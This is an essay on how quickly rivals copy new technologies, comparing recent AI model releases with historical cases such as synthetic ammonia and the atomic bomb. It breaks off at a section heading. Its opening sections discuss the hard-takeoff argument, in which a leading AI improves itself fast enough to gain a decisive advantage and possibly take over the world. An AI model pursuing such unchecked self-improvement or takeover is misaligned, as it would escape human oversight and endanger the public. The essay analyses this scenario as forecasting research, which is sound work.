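# How fast rivals copy AI capabilities, compared with physical inventions

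## What an imitation lag is and why it matters for sudden AI advances

When one company or country first makes a new technology work, rivals usually follow. The time between the first success and a rival's comparable success is the *imitation lag*, and it varies widely. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own four years later, in August 1949. In September 2024 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, meaning a language model trained to work through a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched it on several standard tests within four months, by January 2025.

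Two cases prove little, especially since the Soviet Union had to build reactors and processing plants from scratch, while DeepSeek already had a team training language models. Still, the size of the difference in lag is relevant to an old argument about how AI might develop, which depends heavily on whether rivals can catch up after a sudden advance.

### The missing-piece argument

The *missing-piece argument* is the claim that AI could jump in capability when developers add one last component to others already in place. Similarly, a bicycle without a chain has nearly all its parts, but pushing the pedals doesn't move it. Once a chain is fitted, a small and cheap part, the rider can overtake everyone on foot. The bicycle doesn't get gradually faster before then.

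Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has long warned about advanced AI, made an early version of this argument in *Hard Takeoff* (2008). He noted that chimpanzees share most of their DNA with humans yet achieve nothing comparable. He took this as a hint that general intelligence has a threshold, like "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added". He considered the hint a slight one because evolution had plenty of time to make other changes after the human and chimpanzee lines split.

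The last component could be large or small. *Missing gear for intelligence*, a wiki entry that collects versions of the argument, uses "secret sauce" for a major conceptual breakthrough and "missing gear" for a minor addition with a major effect. A rival can probably rediscover a minor addition sooner than a deep theory. Yudkowsky seems to have agreed. In a passage the entry quotes, he doubts that shallow know-how would take long to redevelop, compared with something like the secrets of how brains compute.

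Suppose one developer finds the chain. If its rivals own chainless bicycles, they can fit chains as soon as they learn what was missing, and the whole field makes the same jump within a few months. A sudden jump gives lasting power only if rivals cannot soon repeat it, or if the leader uses the delay so well that repeating it no longer helps. Yudkowsky relied on the second possibility. He imagined a leading AI that improves itself so fast that a competitor seven days behind faces a technological gulf. A short imitation lag therefore doesn't refute the missing-piece argument by itself, because the outcome also depends on how much the leader can do before rivals catch up.

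Whether such a jump is likely is a separate dispute. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2018 essay that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, which will already have transformed the world. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate between them, Yudkowsky replied that a precursor with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95 percent of the ability. He noted that an almost-critical nuclear pile existed in Chicago perhaps an hour before the first critical one, but it produced no useful power. Similarly, the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not aircraft that flew 80 percent slower.

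Christiano responded to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers try to make AI useful at every stage. If a missing component were valuable, they would use a crude and expensive version early on, so the later jump would be smaller. He also argued that if an AI that could take over the world is worth a given investment, then half that sum was almost certainly worth spending six months earlier on an AI that could merely transform it. Yudkowsky thought this assumed that there were no thresholds. They disagreed about whether a partial version of the last component would provide part of the benefit, and past inventions couldn't settle the question because there are examples of both kinds. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast transition.

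History gives a rough starting estimate of how likely sudden AI advances are. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), by the research group AI Impacts, measures a jump by the years of earlier progress it equals. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that rivals people across most kinds of mental work. A 2007 jump in the strength of chess programs, for instance, equaled a bit over five years of progress. AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years across all technologies. It found no convincing reason to expect AI to be an exception, though it left the question open.

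Its reply to one form of the argument applies directly to copying. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 meters per second, manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, and the spending would use up most of the gain. By the same logic, a gain that large would also attract rivals' money, which should shorten the lag.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* finds two situations in which technologies advance suddenly. In one, so few people are working on a technology that a small team can make several breakthroughs in a row, as the Wright brothers largely did. In the other, nothing works until every part is in place, as with nuclear weapons. Only the second could plausibly apply to AI, given the money now going into it. But a technology can be easy or hard to copy whether it arrives suddenly or gradually, so we can learn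 little about imitation lags from evidence about sudden advances.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how a program continues a piece of text. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. The parameters start out random. During *pre-training*, the developer has the model predict each next word fragment in enormous quantities of text, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct fragment more probable. After trillions of predictions, the model has learned grammar, facts and a fair amount of skill at tasks like programming.

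Pre-training teaches a model to continue text rather than to answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further. They show it examples of good answers. They also let it attempt tasks and reinforce whatever led to answers that human raters prefer or a checking program accepts. Reasoning models get most of their special ability from this later training, especially on math and programming problems, where a computer can check the result.

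Both phases need *compute*, the computing power used to train, test and run AI models, which in practice means thousands of specialized chips. Pre-training also needs huge amounts of ordinary text, and the second phase needs smaller sets of examples, problems and grading rules, which are often expensive to produce. Developers use additional compute for experiments, trying out many design ideas before they commit to a large training run.

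The finished model is a computer file. OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the files of their leading models. These are *closed models*, which outsiders can use only by buying access to the developer's service. An *open-weight model*, such as DeepSeek's reasoning model or Kimi K3, has trained parameters that anyone can download and run, though its developer seldom releases the training data and the full training method.

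Researchers compare AI models using *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A single benchmark covers a narrow range and stops being informative once models solve nearly all of it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). Its statistical method assigns each benchmark a difficulty, the capability needed to score 50 percent, and a slope, which reflects how sharply scores rise around that point. It then gives each model the single capability figure that best predicts all its scores. The *frontier* consists of the most capable publicly known models at a given date.

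### Choosing the clock

An imitation lag can be measured from the first demonstration, the first sale or the first publication of the method, and for a physical product these can be years apart. The lag might end when a rival first attempts a copy, when the copy is equally good, or when the rival produces it on an equal scale.

AI has the same problem on a shorter timescale. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but its employees had been using a model of that name, possibly in a different version, since February 24. Measuring the lag from the announcement leaves out those six weeks. The rival's public release also comes after its own internal success, so the two delays partly cancel, but nobody outside the companies can tell by how much.

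The choice of end point can change the measured lag even more. In Moonshot AI's own comparison, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released seven days earlier, on 19 of 35 benchmarks, which suggests hardly any lag. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier* (2026) objects that the benchmarks leaned heavily on image understanding and on agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions. They included little serious mathematics and nothing on cybersecurity, biology or long documents. Kimi K3's preliminary score on the ECI put it about five months behind American models.

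Equal scale is an even harder standard. A follower's model may give equally good answers, but if the follower has too few chips to run it for millions of users, it still can't do everything the inventor can. For the missing-piece argument, the most relevant lag would run from when the new capability first works inside the front-runner to when a rival can use something equally good in comparable quantity. Public records rarely let us measure that lag.

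### Looking back and looking ahead

The front-runner's *lead* is how far ahead it is, measured in time or in capability. A lead in time can be measured in two ways. The *backward-looking gap* is how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. The *forward-looking gap* is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier.

On a made-up scale, the frontier stands at 100 points in January, 110 in April and 120 in July, and a follower reaches 110 in July. The backward-looking gap is three months, because the frontier reached 110 in April. If the follower also gains 10 points a quarter, it will reach 120 in October, so the forward-looking gap is three months too. If a discovery by the leader instead puts the frontier at 150 in July, the backward-looking gap is still three months. But at its old pace the follower needs four more quarters to reach 150, so the forward-looking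 gap grows to a year.

So a small backward-looking gap offers little reassurance just after a jump. The year in the example is no more reliable, because it assumes that the follower keeps its old pace. A follower that copies the missing piece will catch up sooner.

The figures for Kimi K3 diverge in the same way. Its ECI score fell between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex and the later, stronger GPT-5.4-Pro, which gives a backward-looking gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier* extends the trend of the best Chinese models until it reaches the estimated score of Mythos Preview. That happens in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's launch, with a 90 percent range of roughly 9 to 14 months. Moonshot's own trend is steeper and reaches that score in December 2026, after 8.6 months.

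Those projections count from Mythos Preview's launch in April. The remaining wait is about seven and a half months on the first trend and five on the second if counted from Kimi K3's announcement in July, when the follower's position was known. These estimates depend on a Mythos Preview score converted from Anthropic's own version of the index, and on trends that a single surprising release could change.

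### The four steps of copying

What fills the time between a first success and its imitation? Whatever the technology, a rival has to get through four steps.

One step in copying a capability is learning that it is possible. After Hiroshima, governments that might reasonably have doubted an atomic bomb would work could fund one with confidence. In AI, a public release or a striking benchmark score has the same effect. A front-runner can delay this step by keeping its progress secret. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, expects the leading AI companies to "go quiet" once progress speeds up.

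Next, rivals must learn how it is done. Some of that knowledge is a *spillover*, which reaches rivals without their paying its full cost. Inventors publish, employees talk, and spies steal. Rivals can also learn part of a product's design by studying it once it is on sale. Kokotajlo writes that England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs still carried blueprints and expertise past customs officials.

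The rival must then obtain the inputs. For a bomb these include uranium or plutonium and the plants to produce them, and for a language model they are mainly compute, data and skilled staff.

The last part is building and debugging, which turns instructions into something that works. Much of it depends on *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people gain from practice and that documents do not convey. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American bomb program, and still needed four more years to build its own bomb, which suggests that learning how to build one was not the longest delay. Yudkowsky saw something similar in AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He thought many of its ingredients had precedents elsewhere in the field, but that only DeepMind knew how to combine them.

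These steps overlap, so the lag is not simply the sum of their durations. A rival may also have finished some of them for other reasons before the front-runner succeeds. An AI company with a large data center and an experienced training team already has most of the inputs and much of the know-how, and may need only to hear that something works and roughly how. The missing-piece argument assumes this kind of situation, with every component but one in place. If rivals have those components too, the lag is the time they need to discover the last one and make it work. That could still be long if the front-runner keeps the discovery secret or the last component needs far more compute than the rivals have.

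## How long competitors took to copy new products, 1887 to 1986

*First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) measures how long competitors took to begin entering the American market after each of 46 major new physical products first went on sale. The average fell from almost 33 years around the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

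These times run from a product's first sale to the arrival of competitors, whether or not the competitors' products were as good. They leave out any lead the inventor had in the laboratory. Even so, the most recent average is 41 months, far longer than open-weight AI models have trailed the frontier.

### Why the wait shortened

Later products were often more complicated, which should have slowed copying, but engineers and technical knowledge also moved around more easily, which should have sped it up. Agarwal and Gort attributed most of the fall in copying time to a decline in the first mover's absolute cost advantage, meaning its ability to make the product more cheaply than a newcomer at any volume.

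Suppose a pioneer's experienced staff can build a machine for $80, while a newcomer that is still learning spends $120. If the machine sells for $100, the newcomer stays out. Once it can hire people who already know the work, its cost drops below $100 and it can enter at a profit. Growing markets also encouraged entry, because another producer could sell enough to recover the cost of a factory.

Lieberman and Montgomery's 2012 review of research on early entry, *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, cites a 2003 study that also found followers entered faster in newer product categories. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* reports that about 27 percent of the technologies that American companies passed to their subsidiaries in developed countries in the 1960s were less than five years old, compared with about 75 percent between 1969 and 1978. Those companies were sharing know-how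 with their own subsidiaries, so the increase shows only that technical knowledge could travel faster than before, not that rivals obtained it faster.

### What a copy cost

In 1981, Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first systematic measurements of the cost of copying. They collected data on 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the American Northeast, choosing the firms and products more or less at random. Rivals had already copied 34 of the products. For each of the other 14, the innovating firm estimated what copying it would require.

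*Imitation cost* included every expense of bringing the copy to market, including research, a prototype or pilot plant, equipment, and the start of manufacturing and marketing. If the original product had a patent, the cost of inventing around the patent was added. *Imitation time* ran from the start of the imitator's own applied research to the day its product went on sale. The study compared both figures with the innovator's own cost and time, measured in the same way.

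On average, imitation cost about 65 percent as much as the original innovation and took about 70 percent as long, a modest saving given that the imitator could see a finished product. Both figures varied widely. For about half of the products, the imitator needed either less than 40 percent of the innovator's time or more than all of it.

For roughly one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, even though the imitator wasn't building something better. Often the innovator had more experience with related products and processes, and Mansfield notes that patents don't disclose this kind of tacit knowledge. An imitator can also skip some of the innovator's research, but it still has to pay for its own plant.

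A rival's own research also affects how fast it can copy. Mansfield found that firms and countries with large research budgets tended to adopt other people's technology quickly. He argued that companies do research partly so they can understand and respond to what others invent. Few firms may be able to do so. *Sequential Innovation, Patents, and Imitation* (Bessen and Maskin, 2000) draws on a survey by Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in which firms in more than a hundred manufacturing industries reported that typically only a few others could duplicate their innovations. An average over all competitors would therefore understate how quickly the best-prepared ones can copy, and those are the ones that matter most to a front-runner's lead.

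### Rivals knew long before they could build

Mansfield's imitation time starts when the rival begins work, so it leaves out any earlier wait for news of the product and details of how it works. In a 1985 study, Mansfield asked 100 American firms how quickly such information leaked. On average, rivals learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They generally learned in detail what the product or process was and how it worked within about a year.

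Details leak sooner than decisions, but the two delays are measured from different starting points. The delay for decisions starts when a company decides to go ahead, when there may be little to see. Lieberman and Montgomery read the delay for details as starting when the product is introduced, after which anyone can buy one and take it apart.

Reverse engineering, or taking products apart, is only one way firms learn about rivals' products. Firms in the survey by Levin and colleagues also learned by talking to the innovator's employees, reading publications and patent filings, attending technical meetings and buying licenses, according to *Idea Diffusion and Property Rights* (Jovanovic and Wang, 2025). Lieberman and Montgomery also list plant tours and employees who change jobs.

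Engineers at competing firms share some know-how with each other. *The Sources of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) explains that much of what engineers need is too specialized to appear in print. They can develop it themselves, which is slow and expensive, or ask someone who already knows, and that person often works for a firm making a similar product.

Rivals usually had the information within a year or so, but copying took much longer. Four years after introduction, 40 percent of the successful patented products in the 1981 sample still had no imitator. The leak figures come from a different set of firms, and patents delayed some of the copies, but the difference is large enough to suggest that for many products, the steps after learning how to make them took most of the time.

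How far a rival lags behind depends partly on when it starts. Suppose a firm spends five years on a product and decides after the first year to go ahead with development. A rival hears of the decision 12 to 18 months later and starts at once. If it takes 70 percent as long as the innovator, or three and a half years, it launches only six to twelve months behind. A rival that waits until the product is on sale launches three and a half years behind. The early starter would probably need longer than average because it has no finished product to study, but a leak during development can still remove much of the innovator's lead before launch.

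Published research spreads faster than technology does. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* reports that, among the same companies, the most common delay before one firm cites another's work is 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These delays are consistent with the one-year leak because a firm can cite something only after doing further work of its own, so they include the time spent using an idea as well as learning it.

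### Patents, secrecy and lead time

For most products in the 1981 study, patents did little to stop rivals who knew how a product worked from selling their own. Firms estimated that patents had raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11 percent, and that patenting the unpatented products would have raised it by about 6 percent. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have made copying cheaper and faster, because the application would have disclosed what the firm was keeping secret.

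Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, sorted 33 of the products by how much a patent raised, or would have raised, the cost of copying. The increase was below 20 percent for 23 of them, but 100 percent or more for six. Prescription drugs had the highest median increase, about 30 percent, because a competitor could otherwise work out a drug's composition cheaply.

Firms believed that patents had delayed imitators by less than a few months for about half of the innovations, and by four years or more for about 15 percent.

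Innovators relied more on being early than on patents. Bessen and Maskin report that managers surveyed by Levin and colleagues rated patents far behind lead time (the head start over rivals) and the learning curve (the fall in unit cost as a producer gains experience). *First Mover Advantages and Optimal Patent Protection* (Scherer, 2015) cites two surveys about weaker patent rights. Twenty-five British companies said they would cut research spending by 8 percent on average if they had to license all their patents at reasonable royalties. One hundred American companies said that about 14 percent of the inventions they had introduced would not have been developed without patents. Firms may not predict their own behavior well, but both results suggest that most innovators expected to profit even if others could legally copy them.

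Scherer explains that innovators have some protection because rivals need time to recognize an innovation's value and then do their own development work, which for an airliner can take as long as the original did. Innovators can also hide production methods, which are harder to inspect than products, and buyers tend to trust the first brand they know. These advantages can keep a rival from winning many customers even after it has a working copy.

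Scherer also calculated how long a head start an innovator needs to recover its research costs without patents. He assumed that imitators arrive two, three or four years after launch and then erode the innovator's market share by 10, 15 or 20 percent a year. In a large market, research was profitable under every combination. In the smallest market, it was never profitable if imitators arrived after two years. If they arrived after three years, it was profitable only at 10 percent erosion, and if they arrived after four, only at 10 or 15 percent. These results depend on his assumed costs and market sizes, so they aren't estimates for any real industry, but they show that the same lead is worth much more in a larger market.

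Jovanovic and Wang reach a similar view of patents from more recent data. Only about 18 percent of American firms that do research seek any patent protection, and fewer than 1.5 percent of granted patents are litigated. They treat copying without payment as the normal case. In their model, a government that slows copying to lengthen the innovator's lead raises the innovator's profit but delays output growth and makes society as a whole worse off.

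### How far to trust the averages

An average interval can include only products that competitors eventually copied, so it leaves out those that had not been copied and makes copying look faster than it was. The problem is worst for recent products. When Agarwal and Gort published in 2001, a product launched in 1986 had been on the market for only 15 years, so a 33-year lag could not yet have appeared.

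Some of the measured fall may therefore be an artifact, though probably not most of it. If half of the products from 1967 to 1986 still had no competitor and were missing from the average, the true average would return to 33 years only if each of those products waited more than 60 years for its first rival. The 1981 study partly avoids the problem by including 14 products that nobody had copied, but it relies on the innovators' own estimates.

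A list of "major" innovations may favor products that were easy to copy, because a product can look important in hindsight when dozens of firms rushed to make it. A product that only one firm ever managed to make might have stayed small and never reached the list. This would make the average copying times too short in every period. Mansfield's team picked from recently introduced products, before anyone knew which would become famous, so this bias should affect their figures less.

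The samples are also small. If the 46 products were spread evenly over the century, there would be about nine for each 20-year period, and one product with a hundred-year monopoly would add some 11 years to that period's average. The early average is also a poor description of the American car industry. By Jovanovic and Wang's count, the industry grew from three firms in 1895 to more than 200 by 1910, a period when competitors supposedly took three decades to arrive. The number of personal computer producers grew at a similar pace eight decades later, from two in 1975 to more than 430 in 1992.

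In both, the number of producers rose slowly, then quickly, then leveled off. Jovanovic and Wang reproduce this S-shaped curve with one equation. If *N* firms could potentially make the product and *k* already do, the number of producers grows at the rate

d*k*/d*t* = γ*k*(*N* − *k*),

where γ measures how easily an idea passes from one firm to another. An outsider's chance of copying in any short period is γ*k*, so it rises with the number of firms it can learn from. With 100 producers it is over 30 times higher than with three. The curve fits the early growth of 18 American industries, including cars and computers.

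A good fit doesn't prove that firms entered gradually because they were learning from other producers, since falling input prices can have the same effect. The basic version also assumes that copying is free, which contradicts Mansfield's figure of 65 percent, although adding an entry cost gives similar results. The work is most useful as a reminder that the first competitor's arrival is a poor guide to how soon a product becomes widely available.

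It can also be unclear who was first. Lieberman and Montgomery consider Xerox the pioneer of plain-paper copiers, and they object to a well-known study of 36 product categories that classed it as a follower in copiers. The choice of category changes the date from which an imitation lag is measured. They also warn that data sources may go back only to the first firm that succeeded commercially, leaving out earlier ones that failed. In the 36-category study, 47 percent of pioneers failed. The omission matters less for measuring an imitation lag than for studying whether being first is an advantage, because the lag isn't measured from a failed product.

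Quality is harder to account for because a competitor's first product may be much worse than the original, and the innovator keeps improving its own. Bessen and Maskin cite an earlier study of 23 major innovations that found an average of 19 later improvements to each. A rival that matches the original version several years later may still be behind the current one. The time until a comparable product appeared was therefore probably longer than 3.4 years.

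Other delays had little to do with difficulty. Competitors often stay out because they aren't yet sure that anyone wants the product. Bayus, Kang and Agarwal (2007) studied 30 new markets and found that few firms competed at first, with a surge of entry before the market's growth stage. The pattern varied widely, with new entrants making up a large fraction of the early competitors in some markets, such as compact disc players, radios and turbojet engines, but not in others. If rivals were waiting for evidence of demand, the interval before they entered overstates how long they needed to make a copy. Waiting for demand may explain part of the 33 years, since Agarwal and Gort found that market growth had helped to shorten the wait.

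In the 1960s, Japanese semiconductor firms took just over a year on average to get from an initial discovery to a commercial imitation, according to a 1971 estimate that Bessen and Maskin cite. Patents in the industry were weak, engineers often moved between firms, and companies exchanged technical information formally and informally. Semiconductors require specialized factories, so this example shows that physical products didn't always take long to copy.

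## Synthetic ammonia: published chemistry that rivals could not quickly build

Mansfield found that firms usually learned how a rival's product worked long before they could sell one like it. Synthetic ammonia is an extreme example, and historians have documented it well enough to show what took rivals so long. The German chemical company BASF opened the first factory in September 1913, a year after one of its chemists had described the process at a congress in New York. General Chemical, an American company, did not have its own version running until August 1921, and the British did not until about 1923.

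### What Haber and Bosch solved

Crops can use nitrogen only when it is combined with other elements, and explosives factories need it in that form too. In the early 1900s much of the supply came from sodium nitrate mined in Chile. Air is nearly four-fifths nitrogen, so chemists wanted to combine it with hydrogen to make ammonia:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇄ 2NH₃

The reaction runs in both directions. It is far too slow when cold, and heat speeds it up but also breaks ammonia back into its elements. High pressure favors ammonia, because four molecules of gas become two. A factory therefore needed a good catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up, and equipment that could hold hot gas at high pressure, but nobody had both. *The Synthetic Nitrogen Industry in World War I* (Travis, 2015) describes how earlier researchers gave up one after another because of low yields and explosions.

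Fritz Haber, a physical chemist in Karlsruhe, and his assistant Robert Le Rossignol solved both problems on a laboratory bench. Le Rossignol built a steel vessel and a special valve to work with a compressor that reached 200 atmospheres. In March 1909 they found that the rare metal osmium turned about 5 percent of the gas into ammonia. That was enough, because their apparatus cooled the mixture, drew off the liquid ammonia and recirculated the remaining gas. On July 1 Haber demonstrated it to Carl Bosch, BASF's nitrogen specialist. A seal bolt gave way and Bosch went home, but his colleague Alwin Mittasch stayed and the next day watched the apparatus run for five hours, producing about two cubic centimeters of ammonia a minute.

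BASF then bought around 100 grams of osmium. That was probably most of the world's supply, so the company needed a cheaper catalyst. Mittasch's group tested 2,500 mixtures of metals in more than 6,500 experiments and settled on iron with small amounts of other substances.

The converter, the vessel in which the reaction takes place, was at least as hard to build. BASF's steel tubes burst, and the engineers first blamed nitrogen. Bosch found that hydrogen was entering the hot steel and combining with its carbon to form methane, which left the metal blistered and brittle. In February 1911 he solved this by giving the converter two walls. The inner wall was soft iron, which contains too little carbon for hydrogen to attack. Hydrogen seeped through it, lost its pressure and escaped through small holes in a strong outer wall.

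BASF also had to make very pure gas, since carbon monoxide left over from making hydrogen poisons the catalyst. It started building the factory at Oppau in September 1912, and a year later the plant was producing 20 tons a day. Development had taken four years and two months from the demonstration. BASF's *1913 / First Ammonia Synthesis Plant* dates the work from 1908, which would make it about five years.

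### What outsiders could read

Rivals spent no time on the first step of copying, which was learning that synthetic ammonia was possible, because Haber and Le Rossignol published their work in a German journal. In a New York lecture in September 1912, August Bernthsen of BASF discussed the substances that strengthen or poison the catalyst.

The patents were less helpful to rivals. In the abstract of a British patent of May 1910, BASF specified a reaction vessel "capable of withstanding pressure", but it did not have a converter that reliably did so until nine months later. Travis judges that such patents protected the owner without disclosing enough for anyone else to use the method.

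### The attempts to copy it

General Chemical began studying the process in about 1913 and built a small pilot plant in 1915 and 1916. In 1917, with the United States at war, the government instructed it to build a full plant at Sheffield, Alabama. The plant was partly complete by September 1918, but poor converters and catalyst problems kept it from ever fully working, and the government abandoned it.

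A lack of money or effort probably doesn't explain this, because the government also commissioned an enormous factory at nearby Muscle Shoals. Builders broke ground in February 1918 and finished in just over eight months, despite heavy rain and an influenza epidemic. That factory used the cyanamide process, an older way of capturing nitrogen that needed more power. American Cyanamid had been running this process since 1910, while General Chemical had only its pilot plant to learn from.

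General Chemical's wartime work eventually led to a working plant. According to *First Steps* (Travis, 2021), its chemists had a suitable steel and a better catalyst by 1919. The company then joined with the Solvay Process Company, which received details of BASF's catalyst from a British partner. Their plant at Syracuse, New York, began producing 9 tons a day in August 1921, but its ammonia was at first too impure for refrigeration, the main market.

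Britain organized its research on synthetic ammonia in June 1916. Its researchers were unusually well qualified, and one of them, Harold Greenwood, had worked with Haber just before the war, but they made only small amounts of ammonia in the laboratory. The government acquired a site at Billingham in 1918, but according to Grace's Guide's *Synthetic Ammonia and Nitrates*, it suspended work when the war ended.

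The chemical company Brunner, Mond bought the Billingham site in April 1920. In 1925 the government told Parliament that it had advertised the property widely and found no other suitable applicant (Hansard, 1925). Travis dates the company's experimental plant to 1921, although Grace's Guide's *ICI Billingham Division* lists under 1920 an earlier pilot plant making ammonia at another site. Travis dates the start of production at Billingham to 1923. Science Museum Group's *ICI (Fertilizer & Synthetic Products) Limited* gives 1923 as the year the factory was established, so its first substantial output may have come somewhat later.

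In France and Italy, the successful rivals designed their own processes. Georges Claude, a French specialist in liquefying gases, used pressures of about 1,000 atmospheres. *The Early Development of the Casale Process* (Francisci and Travis, 2024) dates Claude's patent to March 1917 and his first public demonstration to February 1920. By that November he was making 60 to 70 liters of liquid ammonia an hour, or roughly a ton a day.

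Luigi Casale, an Italian chemist who had studied in Berlin, started in 1917 and worked at around 800 atmospheres. His first large converter cracked above 400 °C for the same reason as BASF's. He then ran cold incoming gas along the inside of the outer wall, which kept it too cool for hydrogen to damage and let him use ordinary steel. His converter at Terni reached about 200 kilograms a day in April 1920. Francisci and Travis date his first 2-ton converter to September 1922, while the 2015 history has it running in the autumn of 1921. Francisci and Travis's later study draws on Italian archives and is probably more reliable.

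The table compares these projects, using the later date for Casale.

| Project | Work began | Working output | Time taken | Time after Oppau opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASF, Oppau | July 1909 | September 1913, 20 tons a day | 4 years | |
| Claude, France | by March 1917 | November 1920, about 1 ton a day | under 4 years | 7 years |
| General Chemical, Syracuse | about 1913 | August 1921, 9 tons a day | about 8 years | 8 years |
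| Casale, Terni | 1917 | September 1922, 2 tons a day | about 5 years | 9 years |
| Britain, Billingham | June 1916 | 1923 | about 7 years | about 10 years |

None of the rivals was clearly faster than BASF, even though they all knew from the start that the process worked. They also built smaller plants or, in Britain's case, finished much later.

### Where the years went

BASF had found its catalyst through thousands of experiments, but a rival with a sample could shorten that work. American officers visited Oppau in 1919 and took some of the catalyst home, probably without permission. A government laboratory that opened in Washington that March used the samples, and probably German patents too, to develop a similar catalyst. Even with a catalyst to analyze, the laboratory needed about five years to develop a complete process, which was making 3 tons a day by 1924.

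Seized German patents were mainly useful as legal protection. In 1923 the directors of Casale's American company, Niagara Ammonia, approved taking a license to a German process from the body that held the confiscated patents. Travis quotes them as wanting it "only as a measure of defense" in case somebody challenged Casale's patents. They already had a working process and were importing the machinery from Italy.

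Brunner, Mond sent a team to BASF's Oppau factory for over five weeks in the spring of 1919, but the visit was of limited help. The French, who occupied the area and had commercial plans of their own, did not let visitors dismantle anything, so the team could not measure the important part of a converter, which was inside. At the end of the trip, thieves sawed through the floor of a locked railway wagon and took the team's notes and drawings. The company later obtained research details from its American partners but still could not design a converter.

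It overcame this by paying two Alsatian engineers, August Koebele and René Adler, who said they had worked on BASF's high-pressure equipment. In December 1920 they sold it detailed drawings of Merseburg, BASF's larger wartime plant, and suggestions for improving the plant. Billingham's equipment closely followed that design.

Much of the knowledge Brunner, Mond bought was secret rather than tacit. BASF could have written down how a double wall withstands hydrogen, but it chose not to tell its rivals enough to build one. The tacit part was skill in the workshop. Le Rossignol had to make every joint in his apparatus gas-tight or the experiment would fail, and one of his own seals failed in front of Bosch. People learn this skill by making joints, finding the leaks and trying again, not from written instructions, and Oppau's converters were eight meters tall and ran at about 200 atmospheres.

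That may be why Brunner, Mond still needed more than two years after buying the drawings. BASF had built Oppau in one year, after its team had spent three years breaking converters. Some of the difference could also be ordinary delay in financing and construction, but we can't tell from the records how much.

Securing hydrogen and electricity also took time. Casale's first employer made hydrogen for the Italian military and couldn't spare enough for his experiments, so in 1918 he moved to a company with a surplus. He fell out with that company and returned to his first employer. A cyanamide manufacturer then used an old contract to stop the local utility from selling electricity to his backers, until they made a deal with the manufacturer in January 1921.

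### How much of the lag was technical

Before the war, most countries had little reason to hurry because they could buy Chilean nitrate. The Allies went on importing two to three million tons of it a year between 1915 and 1917, and German submarines made that supply look unsafe only in about 1916. A count that starts at Oppau's opening therefore includes nearly three years in which hardly anyone outside Germany was seriously trying to copy the process.

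The Armistice made the work much less urgent, and Billingham was not sold until seventeen months later. Coke ovens supplied American factories with plenty of ammonia, which weakened the case for a large synthetic plant.

Leaving out those 17 months shortens the British effort from about seven years to five and a half. That probably subtracts too much, because the visit to Oppau took place during those months. General Chemical took about six years, counting from its pilot plant. Casale's side claimed in court that his dispute had cost him two years, and an expert panel agreed that it had delayed him. Subtracting the full two years, a figure from an interested party, would leave him with about three years of technical work.

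Claude and Casale count as imitators even though they invented their own processes, because an imitation lag is measured to a comparable success, whatever its design. Both men also started out knowing that high pressure and a catalyst would work. Leaving them out would make the lag longer, because the remaining projects were slower. BASF helped to create these competitors by refusing to license its process. The French government extracted technical assistance from BASF in a contract of November 1919, but the resulting plant, which opened at Toulouse in 1927, used Casale's process.

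With these allowances, rivals needed three to six years of work, roughly half of the seven to ten years by which they trailed Oppau. The estimate would be higher if rivals had to match the size of BASF's plant, since Casale's first converter made a tenth of what Oppau made in 1913.

Copying went much faster when the owner of a process helped. Casale sold licenses and supplied the machines. His first customer, the Japanese industrialist Shitagau Noguchi, signed in December 1921 and had a plant running by about September 1923. It worked well enough that he ordered two more converters. The Washington laboratory gave its results away from 1924, and its staff supervised construction of a plant in Seattle that year. Noguchi's 21 months included the time to build a factory and ship heavy equipment from Italy to Japan, which suggests that the owner's help could save a newcomer one to four years.

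## The atomic bomb: a four-year lead

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on July 16, 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on August 29, 1949, four years and six weeks later. The Soviets copied the bomb in about half the seven to ten years by which rivals trailed BASF's ammonia process, even though BASF had described its process in public and the United States tried to keep the bomb secret. Britain followed in October 1952, France in February 1960 and China in October 1964, roughly 7, 14½ and 19 years after the first American test.

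The French and Chinese lags mostly reflect late starts, since neither government had a serious bomb program before the mid-1950s. The British lag is more informative because British scientists had worked on the American bomb, yet Britain still finished three years after the Soviet Union, which the war had devastated. Knowing how to make a bomb was evidently not enough to make one quickly. The historian Michael Gordin points out in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that no country has built a bomb in less time than the Manhattan Project, which took about three and a half years.

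### The threshold and the factories

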